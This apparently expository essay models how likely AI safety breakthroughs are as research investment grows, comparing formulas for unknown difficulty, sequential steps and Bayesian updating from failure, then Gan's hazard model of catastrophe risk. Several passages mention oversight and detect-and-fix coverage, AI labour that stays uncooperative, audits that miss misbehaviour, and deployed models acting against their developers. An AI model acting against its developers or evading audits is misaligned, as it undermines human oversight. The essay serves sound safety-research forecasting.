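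### When nobody knows how much work is needed

Cotton-Barratt, who developed the fixed-work idea for the Global Priorities Project, wanted to estimate the chance of success when nobody knows the difficulty, $D$, even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty, such as 100 to 1,000 researcher-years, should have more than a 30 percent chance of containing $D$.

Beliefs this vague form a wide, smooth hump on a logarithmic scale. Cotton-Barratt approximates the hump with a flat box that runs from $E_0$, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, to $E_1$, the most that could plausibly be necessary. To pass the 30 percent test, $E_1$ has to be at least about 2,150 times $E_0$. The probability that the problem takes no more than $E$ is the fraction of the box to the left of $E$:

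$$F(E) = \frac{\ln(E/E_0)}{\ln(E_1/E_0)}$$

The breakthrough rate follows in three steps. The slope of $F$ gives the chance that the next unit of effort solves the problem, as someone would have judged it before work began:

$$F'(E) = \frac{1}{E\,\ln(E_1/E_0)}$$

But people have already spent $E$ without success, so they can rule out the part of the box to the left of $E$. The probability that remains is

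$$1 - F(E) = \frac{\ln(E_1/E)}{\ln(E_1/E_0)}.$$

Dividing the slope by this gives a chance of $1/(E\ln(E_1/E))$ per unit of effort. Since people add $I$ units a year, the breakthrough rate is

$$b = \frac{I}{E\,\ln(E_1/E)} = \frac{g_E}{\ln(E_1/E)},$$

where $g_E = I/E$ is the growth rate of cumulative effort.

Suppose a field has used 100 researcher-years, employs 20 researchers, and might need as many as 100,000 researcher-years for a breakthrough. Cumulative effort $E$ is growing at 20 percent a year, so the breakthrough rate is 0.2/6.9, or about 0.029 a year. If the same 20 people work for five more years without success, $E$ reaches 200, its growth rate falls to 10 percent, and the breakthrough rate falls to 0.016 a year, because each year's work now covers a smaller part of the logarithmic scale.

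A growing field does better. If cumulative effort keeps growing at 20 percent a year, compounded continuously, it reaches the top of the box in about 34.5 years. As Cotton-Barratt notes, each year along the way is equally likely to bring the solution, judged from the present. In this example, the chance is about 2.9 percent for each year. The breakthrough rate still rises over time because it is conditional on all earlier years having failed. After 17 years it has doubled. Near $E_1$ it rises without limit, but only because the box has a sharp edge, whereas real beliefs about difficulty presumably tail off.

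Because the formula uses a logarithm, a large error in the estimate of how much spending success requires has a much smaller effect on the result. In a rough calculation for nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumes research spending of \$5 billion a year, a benefit of \$1,000 billion a year from success, and a 50 percent chance of success by the time total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar then produces about \$22 of benefit. If reaching that 50 percent chance took a ten-thousandfold increase instead, the benefit would fall only to about \$11.

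This works only if success is already plausible and the uncertainty is spread over the whole range. If a problem includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of the unknown part, it can't be solved with less. If a slow method is sure to work after 100,000 units, the probability has a spike at that point. Someone who expects a new safety method to need years of routine testing should add that testing separately instead of treating it as part of the unknown difficulty.

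Logarithmic returns can also arise in a field with many problems, a case Cotton-Barratt discusses in a later article. Imagine 40 safety problems whose difficulties span four factors of ten, with about ten problems in each. Each tenfold increase in the effort spent on every problem then solves about ten more. This logarithmic pattern would appear in the record of solved problems, not just in people's beliefs about a single problem.

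### What failure teaches

There is another version of the unknown-difficulty model, with no upper limit. Someone who has no idea of the scale of a problem can use a Pareto distribution, under which the breakthrough rate is

$$b = \alpha\,g_E,$$

where $\alpha$ is larger for problems that seem easier. Fallenstein and Mennen had earlier proposed this distribution for the difficulty of building AGI. Cotton-Barratt suspects that people find it easier to guess the width of a box than the value of $\alpha$.

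Almost the same formula comes out of the memoryless model if nobody knows $\lambda$, the productivity of research. Suppose people's beliefs about $\lambda$ follow a gamma distribution, a common choice for quantities that must be positive. After an effort of $E$ without success, their expected breakthrough rate is

$$b = \frac{\alpha I}{\beta + E},$$

where $\beta$ reflects how firmly they held their original beliefs. Once $E$ is much larger than $\beta$, this is practically $\alpha g_E$. Someone watching from outside therefore can't tell a fixed but unknown amount of work from random breakthroughs at an unknown rate. Both predict that a constant team becomes less likely to succeed the longer it fails.

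*Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (Malueg and Tsutsui, 1997) models firms racing to make an innovation without knowing how easy it is. As time passes without success, they become more pessimistic, spend less and sometimes drop out.

Doraszelski's model implies the opposite, since ten years of failed research leave a firm with more knowledge and a better chance of a breakthrough. Real research probably has both effects. A decade of failed attempts to make AI models honest would teach researchers something useful, but would also be evidence that the problem is hard. If a model includes only one of these effects, its assumptions alone determine whether a long run of failure raises or lowers the estimated chance of a breakthrough.

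Davidson, in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, used the pessimistic kind of updating to forecast AGI. Each year of AI research counts as a trial that might have succeeded. If the first trial has a chance of 1 in $X$, then under Davidson's preferred settings the chance after $n$ failures is

$$\frac{1}{n+X}.$$

With $X = 300$ and trials starting in 1956, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 4 percent. The forecast is old and does not cover safety research, but the same method would apply there. It also gives a reason not to read too much into failure. After 64 unsuccessful years, the yearly chance falls only from 1 in 300 to about 1 in 364, because quick success was already unlikely at 1 in 300.

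### When several breakthroughs must come in order

Safety might need more than one breakthrough. Researchers might first have to find out how a model represents its goals, then learn how to change them, and then find a way to keep them stable as the model learns. If there are $n$ such steps, each has a constant breakthrough rate $r$, and nobody can begin one before finishing the last, the chance of completing them all by time $t$ is

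$$P = 1 - e^{-rt}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{(rt)^k}{k!}.$$

When $rt$ is small, this is roughly $(rt)^n/n!$, which shrinks quickly as steps are added. The table compares three problems that each take ten years on average.

| Years of work | One step, rate 0.1 a year | Three steps, 0.3 a year each | Ten steps, 1 a year each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.36% | 0.00001% |
| 5 | 39% | 19% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 63% | 58% | 54% |
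| 20 | 86% | 94% | 99.5% |

When a problem has many steps, an early finish becomes very unlikely because every step has to go unusually fast. A very late finish also becomes unlikely, since fast and slow steps tend to balance out. If AGI might arrive in a year or two, treating a ten-step problem as a single breakthrough therefore makes the outlook far too optimistic, even if the average time is right.

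Economists have used this kind of model for patent races since the 1980s, partly to account for firms' past progress. A firm that has completed two stages is ahead of one that has completed none. But, as Doraszelski points out, each stage is still memoryless, so a firm that has spent nine years on the second stage is no closer to finishing it than one that began it yesterday.

The chance of finishing by a given time depends on whether the steps must be done in order, as well as on how many there are. If three teams could work on the three steps at the same time, each with a rate of 0.3 a year, the chance of finishing all three in the first year would be 1.7 percent, nearly five times as high as when the steps must be done in order.

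The calculation also assumes that an easy first step is no evidence that the others are easy. Suppose instead that alignment is equally likely to be easy, with a rate of 1 a year for each of three steps, or hard, with a rate of 0.1. The chance of finishing within a year is then about 4 percent, whereas using the average rate of 0.55 for every step gives only 1.8 percent. Most of the chance of an early finish comes from the possibility that the whole problem is easy.

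Davidson also tried models in which AGI needs several achievements in sequence. These models made AGI less likely in the first few decades of research but hardly changed the forecast for 2036, because Davidson assumed nothing about how many of the steps researchers had completed by 2020. A sequential model of safety would have the same problem, because its forecast would depend on how many steps remain, and researchers don't agree on what the steps are.

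### What models of AI use instead

Kapelko's model with an alignment fund comes closest to including safety breakthroughs that accumulate, but its input is money, and its curve could equally describe steady learning. Other recent models include no random safety breakthroughs.

Some models take safety progress as given. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed. There is no risk as long as the more advanced company stays below the threshold. Neither company can make the threshold rise faster, so the model can explain why companies might wait for safety research but not what they would gain by funding more of it.

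In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), the capacity to oversee AI is a stock with its own production function, and it grows as AI labour shifts into oversight. One example uses the equation

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{\theta A}{S},$$

where $A$ is AI labour and $\theta$ is the share of it that goes to oversight. Starting from almost nothing, four times as much cumulative oversight labour produces only twice as much oversight. The paper draws the modest conclusion that the powers in the production function deserve measurement alongside the safety budget, and warns against taking the ratio of oversight to capability as proof of alignment.

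EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* has a more concrete stock, "detect-and-fix coverage", made up of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that deal with known kinds of misbehaviour. A second stock, of ways to fail, grows as AI systems do more of the work. Control improves or erodes continuously and is never won or lost at a single moment. With the paper's central settings, uncooperative behaviour settles at about 25 percent of AI labour. Detection and repair would have to be three to six times more effective to bring it just under 10 percent.

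These models suit the steady improvement of monitoring better than the search for a new method. Anyone estimating the chance of a safety breakthrough by a given date still has to choose one of the borrowed formulas, and no AI data yet favour any of them.

### What all the formulas assume

All these formulas need a single scale for effort, and Davidson's forecasts show how much the choice of scale matters. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when each trial was a calendar year. It was 8 percent when, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains, a trial was a 1 percent increase in total researcher-years, and 15 percent when it was a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of compute used to develop an AI system. Researchers and compute were both growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials on those scales. Safety researchers face the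 same choice, and cumulative compute could grow quickly while the number of people able to interpret the results barely grows.

The scale also needs a starting point. Suppose that half of the 100 researcher-years in the earlier example went into systems that have nothing in common with current AI. Excluding that work raises the growth rate of cumulative effort from 20 to 40 percent and the breakthrough rate from 0.029 to 0.053 a year. The breakthrough rate rises because the remaining record contains less failure, which makes the problem look easier. In an accumulating model, excluding the same work would lower the rate.

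The problem must also have a solution. If the probability that it does is $p$, then the chance of success is

$$P = p\,(1 - e^{-H}),$$

where $H$ is the breakthrough rate added up over time on the assumption that a solution exists. However much people spend, $P$ never exceeds $p$. Long failure should also make them doubt that there is anything to find. Someone who starts 80 percent sure, and sees no breakthrough by the time $H$ reaches 1.5, should be only 47 percent sure. Davidson gives a 10 percent initial weight to AGI being impossible. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is usually enough to make a best current guess of $p$ and multiply the value of the work by it.

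Guesses about the difficulty of alignment cover almost the whole range. *How hard a problem is alignment* discusses a diagram by Chris Olah of Anthropic with five levels of difficulty, the highest being "impossible". One of the levels is the Apollo programme, which cost roughly \$200 billion in current money. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that little evidence so far rules out alignment being as hard as Apollo. *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'* criticises researchers for often asserting in a single sentence that a solution exists, sometimes supported only by a loose analogy. A $p$ of exactly 1 would be hard to defend on this basis.

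A solution helps only if people recognise it. Cotton-Barratt's update from failure explicitly assumes that they would, since a lack of announced success is no evidence of difficulty if researchers could have overlooked the answer. In safety, mistaking a faulty solution for a real one is probably the bigger danger. Suppose real solutions arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year and attractive but faulty ones at 0.5, and that testing catches 90 percent of the faulty ones while accepting every real one. Half of the solutions that pass will then be faulty. Some evidence suggests that current tests miss problems. EleutherAI's model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same AI system than older audits did, and EleutherAI found support for this in the documents that Anthropic publishes with its models.

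Finally, the basic formulas leave out progress in AI capability. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* makes this assumption explicit, with a safety threshold that rises at the same speed whether companies race or pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* lets the yield of safety research vary with AI capability but holds it constant in its calculations.

The unknown-difficulty formula shows what can go wrong. Suppose more capable AI is harder to make safe, so that the work required grows at a rate $g_D$. Effort then gains on the problem only to the extent that it grows faster than the problem does:

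$$b = \frac{g_E - g_D}{\ln(E_1/E)}$$

Here $E_1$ is the upper limit for AI as it stands at that moment. If cumulative effort grows at 40 percent a year and the required work at 30 percent, the breakthrough rate is a quarter of what it would be if the required work stayed constant. If the required work grows at 40 percent or more, the rate is zero, however large the safety budget. Slowing AI development would help by reducing $g_D$. But if safety researchers rely on stronger models for much of their work, slowing development would also slow the growth of useful effort, and we would need to estimate both effects to tell which is larger.

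## How the predicted breakthrough rate behaves as investment grows

The formulas for the breakthrough rate are easiest to compare on a single investment path. Suppose safety compute starts at 1 unit a year and doubles every six months, the pace that Gan assumes for an AI company's total compute. After $t$ years the flow is $I = 4^t$ units a year, and cumulative effort is

$$E = \frac{4^t - 1}{\ln 4}.$$

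This comes to 2.16 units after one year, 10.8 after two and 45.4 after three. For simplicity, we assume that researchers never duplicate each other's work and no finding goes out of date, so safety knowledge equals cumulative effort.

### Five formulas on the same path

Nobody knows the true breakthrough rate, so this comparison assumes that every formula gives 0.10 a year at the end of year one. That fixes the constant in each formula, which is 0.10/2.16, or about 0.046, for the linear one. The last column is the probability implied by each rate's total over the three years.

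| Formula | Rate at year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Chance of a breakthrough by year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, $0.025\,I$ | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 68% |
| Linear, $0.046\,E$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 2.10 | 76% |
| Square root, $0.068\sqrt{E}$ | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 42% |
| Logarithmic, $0.087\ln(1+E)$ | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 38% |
| Saturating, $0.331\,E/(E+5)$ | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 38% |

By year three, the linear model's breakthrough rate is seven times the saturating model's, although both start at 0.10 and assume the same investment. The probabilities of a breakthrough differ by less, because a breakthrough can happen only once and the high rates come late.

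The gap between the predicted rates keeps widening. On this path the linear rate eventually doubles every six months and the square-root rate every year. The logarithmic rate gains about 0.06 every six months, and the saturating rate can never pass 0.331. At year five the linear formula gives 34 breakthroughs a year, the logarithmic one 0.57 and the saturating one 0.33. If the rate depends on current effort multiplied by accumulated knowledge, it reaches 33.6 a year by year three, implying a typical wait of about a week. Few people would believe that about any research field, which is a reason to distrust a formula once effort has grown far beyond the level at which it was calibrated.

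The predicted rate depends more on where each curve starts to flatten than on the type of formula. The logarithmic formula in the table starts to flatten at around 1 unit of effort. If it started to flatten at 100 units, the rate at year three would be 1.75, close to the linear result, while at 0.1 units it would be 0.20. The 5 in the saturating formula matters in the same way. Knowing that safety research has logarithmic returns is therefore of little use without knowing where the flattening begins.

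There is also a possible confusion with the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt describes for problems of unknown difficulty. There it is the total chance of success that grows with the logarithm of resources, while in the table it is the rate. The unknown-difficulty formula gives a much flatter result. If it too starts from 0.10 at year one, it gives about 0.09 at year three, despite a 21-fold rise in cumulative effort. (To get a rate as low as 0.10 at year one, one has to believe that the problem might need a hundred million times the effort spent so far.)

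The way a model measures investment can flatten the curve just as much. In Gan's model, learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not the amount. A company that keeps the share at 5 percent adds the same quantity of knowledge every month, even though its safety compute doubles twice a year. Gan's model has no breakthroughs, but if the breakthrough rate were proportional to that stock of knowledge and again stood at 0.10 after one year, it would be 0.30 after three, with a 36 percent chance of success by then. So a linear formula that measures investment as a share of compute gives nearly the same forecast as a saturating formula applied to raw compute.

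### What early results could show

Waiting a year or two would reveal little about which of the five formulas fits best, because their predictions for that period hardly differ. The chance of a breakthrough within the first year ranges from 3.8 percent under the linear formula to 5.5 percent under the square-root formula, so the most likely outcome under all five is no breakthrough that year.

Suppose someone initially thinks the linear and logarithmic formulas are equally likely. Two years without a breakthrough have a probability of 75 percent under the linear formula and 81 percent under the logarithmic one, which moves the odds only from 50:50 to 48:52. A third year without a breakthrough moves them to 28:72, but by then most of the growth the person wanted to predict has already happened. Three years without a breakthrough would not help in choosing between the logarithmic and saturating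 formulas, because the probabilities they give for that outcome differ by no more than a tenth of a percentage point.

Distinguishing the linear formula from the square root by counting successes in the first year would require about 850 identical research fields, all starting on the same day. That many would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Safety research has one history, or perhaps a few dozen if one counts separate problems and assumes that they behave alike.

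Demographers struggle with a similar question even though they have far more data. Death rates rise exponentially from middle age, and researchers have long argued over whether the rise slows among the very old. In *Information measures and design issues in the study of mortality deceleration*, Böhnstedt, Gampe and Putter (2021) calculated how many deaths one would need to observe to detect a slowdown. In one of their scenarios, based on French-Canadian women, the parameter that produces the slowdown is 0.043. With about 20,000 people who lived past 90, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.041, nearly as large as the parameter. They also find that leaving out deaths between 80 and 89 would lose around 87 percent of the information. Detecting a slowdown late in a curve therefore also requires data from the earlier part, to establish the trend from which the curve departs.

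### Doubling a constant budget

How much sooner would a breakthrough come if a funder doubled the budget? The answer is simplest when investment is constant. Cumulative effort is then $It$, and if the rate is $\gamma E^{\psi}$, it adds up by time $t$ to

$$H = \frac{\gamma\,I^{\psi}\,t^{\psi+1}}{\psi+1}.$$

The median waiting time is the time at which the chance of success reaches one half, which happens when $H = \ln 2$. Solving for $t$ gives

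$$t_{\text{median}} = \left(\frac{(\psi+1)\ln 2}{\gamma\,I^{\psi}}\right)^{\frac{1}{\psi+1}},$$

so the median wait falls in proportion to investment raised to the power $\psi/(\psi+1)$. Doubling investment cuts it by 29 percent if $\psi$ is 1 and by 21 percent if $\psi$ is one half. Even if findings reinforce each other so strongly that $\psi$ is 2, the cut is 37 percent.

The 20 researchers from earlier, whose breakthrough rate rises by 0.02 each year, have a median wait of 8.3 years. Forty researchers would have a median wait of 5.9 years.

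If a problem needs a known, fixed amount of work, doubling the budget halves the wait. It also halves the median wait in the memoryless case, in the unknown-difficulty model, and when the rate is current effort multiplied by a power of accumulated effort. In all of these, the chance of success by a given date depends only on the total effort by then, so spending twice as fast reaches any given chance in half the time. When the rate depends only on accumulated effort, doubling the budget cuts the median wait by less than half, because each finding adds some chance of a breakthrough in every later year, and a larger budget produces more findings without making those years pass sooner.

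A field that already has a large stock of knowledge gains even less from adding researchers. Suppose the 20 researchers start with 200 researcher-years of useful knowledge, which gives them an initial breakthrough rate of 0.2 a year. The median wait is then 3.0 years, and doubling the staff shortens it only to 2.7, a cut of 10 percent. Most of the chance of success over those three years comes from work already done. This improves the outlook but weakens the case for extra spending on this particular problem.

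In Gan's scenario, learning speeds up less than proportionally with the budget, whereas the figures above assume that twice the budget produces knowledge twice as fast. At the usual safety share of 5 percent of compute, half of learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something from studying the models it has deployed. The other half rises with the square root of the share. Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by 21 percent, and devoting all compute to safety, a twentyfold increase, speeds it up only 2.74-fold. If the breakthrough rate is proportional to knowledge, doubling the share would cut the median wait by 9 percent, and the twentyfold increase would cut it by 40 percent. Gan chose these settings for illustration, but they show how diminishing returns compound, because extra compute speeds up learning less than proportionally and faster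 learning in turn shortens the wait less than proportionally.

### Doubling a growing budget

When investment is growing quickly, doubling it achieves surprisingly little. Suppose a funder doubles investment throughout the running example, so that safety compute starts at 2 units a year and still doubles every six months. The original path reaches 2 units a year after six months, so the doubled path is the original with its first six months removed and the rest happening six months earlier.

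If the removed months had contributed nothing, every breakthrough would come exactly six months sooner. But they did contribute. On the original path, researchers who reach the same level of spending have also accumulated 0.72 units of effort, and they have had an extra half-year in which they might have succeeded. The doubled programme lacks both, so it brings the median date forward by less than six months:

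- by 5.8 months in the memoryless case, from 2.65 years to 2.17;
- by 5.2 months with the linear formula, from 2.53 years to 2.10;
- by 5.0 months with the square root, from 3.30 years to 2.89;
- by 4.7 months with the logarithm, from 3.58 years to 3.19;
- by 4.4 months with the saturating formula, from 3.70 years to 3.33.

Doubling investment can bring the median forward by at most one doubling time under any formula in which more effort, past or present, never lowers the rate. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so its limit on this path is about 20 months. The limit also depends on what counts as investment. If the scarce input is experienced researchers and their number grows at 20 percent a year, the doubling time is about 3.8 years, and doubling the field could bring a breakthrough forward by much more than doubling its compute would.

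Growth doesn't necessarily make investment less valuable. Five months could matter a great deal if AI capability is advancing at the same pace. Doubling safety compute for a while is also cheap early on, when there is little of it.

The growth rate matters much more than the starting level. If safety compute starts at 1 unit a year but doubles every year instead of every six months, with the same productivity, the linear rate at year three is 0.47 a year instead of 2.10. The chance of a breakthrough by then falls from 76 to 38 percent. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) has a parallel result for AI capability, measured by METR's time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. In its model, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving one halves the other. The model assumes that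 algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. The paper calls this assumption contestable, and it excludes runaway improvement through software alone. Likewise, in the power formulas for safety, the breakthrough rate eventually grows at $\psi$ times the growth rate of effort.

### When investment stops

If all investment stops at the end of year two, the memoryless rate immediately falls from 0.40 a year to zero, while a rate that depends only on the stock does not change. The table shows the effect on the chance of a breakthrough by year three.

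| Formula | Investment continues | Investment stops after year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 68% | 24% |
| Linear | 76% | 55% |
| Square root | 42% | 35% |
| Logarithmic | 38% | 34% |
| Saturating | 38% | 35% |

A year without any funding lowers the predicted breakthrough rate by less than 3 percentage points under the saturating formula, because the researchers already know most of what would help, but by 44 points under the memoryless formula. The two formulas therefore support opposite decisions about whether to interrupt a programme, even though they give exactly the same rate at year one.

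If knowledge goes out of date, the breakthrough rate falls after investment halts. If the stock of knowledge shrinks by a fifth each year, then after three years the linear rate has fallen by 49 percent, the square-root rate by 28 percent, the logarithmic rate by 24 percent and the saturating rate by 23 percent. Under formulas with strongly diminishing returns, extra knowledge raises the rate less, so losing knowledge also lowers it less.

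Under the linear formula without decay, the breakthrough rate stays the same after research stops. If the rate is 0.50 a year when every researcher leaves, the formula still gives a 92 percent chance of a breakthrough within the next five years. The version that multiplies knowledge by current effort avoids this problem because its rate falls to zero when research stops.

Real halts are also rarely complete. In Gan's model, a company that gives safety research no compute still learns at half its usual speed, because it keeps studying its deployed models. Its stock of knowledge keeps growing, and each month still removes about 4 percent of all later danger, compared with 8.3 percent at the usual safety share. Whether this is realistic depends on who studies the deployed models and whether they record what they find.

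### Learning from silence

So far we have assumed that the productivity of research is a known constant. If it is uncertain, each year without a breakthrough lowers the estimate of it, and the breakthrough rate that a reasonable observer expects does not keep growing forever.

Let the breakthrough rate be $\theta E^{\psi}$, where the productivity $\theta$ is unknown. As in the memoryless case, suppose that people's beliefs about $\theta$ follow a gamma distribution with shape $\alpha$ and mean $\alpha/\beta$. A small $\alpha$ means that people are very uncertain about $\theta$. The standard deviation equals the mean when $\alpha$ is 1 and is about a third of the mean when $\alpha$ is 10.

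Write $X$ for $E^{\psi}$ added up over time. If the productivity is $\theta$, the chance of having seen no breakthrough so far is $e^{-\theta X}$. Before any research, the belief in each value of $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\theta}.$$

By Bayes' rule, the belief after a period of silence is proportional to this multiplied by the chance of silence:

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}e^{-\beta\theta}\times e^{-\theta X} = \theta^{\alpha-1}e^{-(\beta+X)\theta}.$$

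This is another gamma distribution with the same shape, but $\beta$ has become $\beta + X$. The expected productivity has therefore fallen to $\alpha/(\beta+X)$, and the expected breakthrough rate is

$$b = \frac{\alpha\,E^{\psi}}{\beta + X}.$$

Now let investment grow at a steady rate $g$. After a while, $E$ also grows at $g$, so $E^{\psi}$ grows at $\psi g$. Adding up an exponentially growing quantity over time gives approximately the quantity itself divided by its growth rate, so $X$ is close to $E^{\psi}/(\psi g)$. Eventually $X$ is so large that $\beta$ no longer matters. The $E^{\psi}$ on the top and bottom then cancel, which leaves

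$$b \to \alpha\,\psi\,g.$$

In the running example, $g$ is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 a year. The table compares known and uncertain productivity, again with an expected rate of 0.10 at year one. The rates for uncertain productivity are conditional on having seen no breakthrough by each date.

| Year | Linear, productivity known | Linear, α = 10 | Linear, α = 1 | Square root, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
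| 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.85 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.22 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 34 | 9.9 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Limit | none | 13.9 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The mathematics is the same as in the model that Böhnstedt and colleagues use for mortality. Each person's risk of death rises exponentially with age, but frailer people tend to die earlier. The survivors are increasingly robust, so the group's overall death rate levels off. In forecasting breakthroughs, the optimistic hypotheses correspond to the frail people. If productivity were high, a breakthrough would probably have come by now, so a long period without one shifts most of the probability to the pessimistic hypotheses.

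For every possible value of $\theta$, the true rate continues to rise with effort even when the expected rate plateaus. The plateau is therefore not a sign of diminishing returns or a reason to cut investment. Slower growth in investment would lower the plateau, which is proportional to $g$. If safety compute began to double every year instead of every six months, and there were still no breakthrough, the expected rate would eventually settle at half its former limit.

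A forecaster who extrapolates the rising rate of the first few years will be badly overconfident. After three years without a breakthrough, someone who is sure of the linear formula and its constant gives a 99 percent chance of one in the fourth year. Someone who uses the same formula with an $\alpha$ of 1 gives 66 percent. In the long run, this second forecaster's median further wait settles at exactly one doubling time, which is about six months. The forecaster can keep making that prediction, however many times it has already failed, without being irrational. With the square-root formula, the median wait settles at about a year.

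For constant observation, Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, derive a closely related result. After $T$ years without an event, they put the chance of a further $t$ years without one at

$$\frac{1}{1+t/T},$$

so that after ten quiet years the median further wait is another ten. In both cases there is an even chance of success by the time the total exposure, $X$, has doubled. When nothing is growing, that takes as long as the whole record so far, while under exponential growth it takes a single doubling time.

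Sevilla and Erdil wanted a rule that doesn't depend on how time is divided into trials. In their example, a region has had no earthquakes for a decade. Laplace's older rule gives a two-thirds chance that the next decade will also be quiet if the past decade counts as one trial, but 11/21 if it counts as ten yearly trials. As the divisions get finer, the probability approaches one half, which is what Sevilla and Erdil's formula gives. They warn that their rule overestimates the chance of an early event when the record is short and there was already good reason to expect a long wait, which could well be true of alignment. A few years without a breakthrough are weak evidence either way, so the forecast still depends mostly on the starting beliefs, including $\beta$.

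### How much weight to give to failure

The limit depends on $\alpha$, which is hard to choose. Davidson faces the same choice in forecasting AGI and describes $\alpha$ as a number of "virtual successes". The more virtual successes there are, the more slowly failures lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example in which the first trial has a 1 in 100 chance of success. After 100 failures, the chance falls to 1 in 200 with one virtual success, but only to 1 in 110 with ten.

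Davidson mostly sets $\alpha$ to 1, partly because much smaller values have odd consequences. If the initial estimate is a 1 in 100 chance of success a year, then 50 years of failure are not very surprising, so it would be strange for them to cut the estimate to 1 in 600, as an $\alpha$ of 0.1 would. For safety research, with the linear formula and the six-month doubling time, values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 2 would put the limit between 0.7 and 2.8 a year. The parameter is hard to infer from first principles, but one might hope to estimate it from a broad class of past problems that people have solved, as the Global Priorities Project says of the similar parameter in its own model.

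The expected rate levels off at a positive value only if the true rate grows as a power of effort. With the logarithmic formula and an $\alpha$ of 1, the expected rate peaks at about 0.25 a year around year four, then declines to 0.18 by year ten because the true rate rises too slowly to offset the growing evidence that the problem is hard. With the saturating formula, the expected rate also eventually falls towards zero.

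Davidson's researcher-year forecasts, in which a trial is a 1 percent increase in cumulative effort, also imply a declining breakthrough rate. If cumulative effort grows by a constant percentage each year, the number of trials per year is constant. For safety compute, a doubling every six months gives about 139 trials a year. Suppose each trial initially has a 1 in 1,390 chance of success, so the rate starts at 0.10 a year. With one virtual success, ten years without a breakthrough would halve the rate to 0.05, even though cumulative effort would have grown about a millionfold.

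Finally, there may be no breakthrough to find. Suppose someone starts 80 percent sure that a solution exists, and otherwise uses the linear formula with an $\alpha$ of 1 from the table. If no breakthrough comes, their expected rate rises to 0.55 a year at year three, but then drops to 0.43 at year four and 0.18 at year five, when they are only 13 percent sure that a solution exists. The rate falls steeply because the budget keeps growing, which makes each further year without a breakthrough stronger evidence against a solution than the last. A forecaster less confident in the linear formula should revise more gradually, since returns that diminish faster than expected could explain part of the lack of a breakthrough.

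## How safety knowledge lowers the risk of catastrophe

Safety research can make AI a little less dangerous each month, even if a breakthrough never comes. The chance of catastrophe then depends on whether safety knowledge reduces the danger faster than more capable AI increases it.

Gan has the most detailed model of this kind. In it, a regulator wants to promise that the monthly catastrophe rate will stay below a ceiling. The regulator also wants to promise that no stage of AI development will arrive more than a year later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a foreign rival take the lead. The regulator has to commit before anyone knows how productive safety research is. If research turns out to be unproductive, keeping one promise can mean breaking the other.

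### The danger of running AI and the danger of improving it

Capability, $F$, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The catastrophe rate at any moment is

$$c = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\frac{dF}{dt}\right]e^{-S}.$$

The first term, $h(F)$, which Gan calls state hazard, is the monthly danger of operating a model of capability $F$. The longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers. The second term, $k(F)$, which Gan calls step hazard, is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It is measured per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of progress gives a monthly rate. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) credits the distinction to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and notes that Toby Ord prefers the term "transition risk".

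By itself, a slowdown increases the total danger from operating the current model, but not the danger from developing its successor. Suppose operating a model carries a danger of 0.02 a month, and developing its successor adds 0.06 however long it takes. A company that develops the successor in three months accumulates a hazard of 0.12, while one that takes six months accumulates 0.18. Leaving later models aside, the slower company is safer only if its extra knowledge cuts the average danger by more than a third.

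If safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research can increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that holds capability research to 7.7 percent of compute, which lengthens an 18-month takeoff to 30 months. When safety research has no effect, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues more generally that once a risky technology exists, halting progress is also risky.

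A year-long pause at the start is an exception because it lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything. The earliest model is not very dangerous to operate, and compute keeps growing during the pause, so the company later passes through the dangerous capability levels more quickly. This assumes that step hazard depends only on how far capability advances. If catching up quickly were itself dangerous, the benefit could disappear.

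Safety knowledge, $S$, multiplies both dangers by $e^{-S}$. Gan measures knowledge by this effect, so an increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves both dangers for the current model and every later one.

### Where the 8.3 percent comes from

Safety knowledge grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = a\,y(s), \qquad y(s) = \frac12 + \frac12\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}},$$

where $a$ is the productivity of safety research and $s$ is the safety share. The learning multiplier, $y$, equals 1 at the usual share of 5 percent. The constant half is the learning that needs no dedicated compute.

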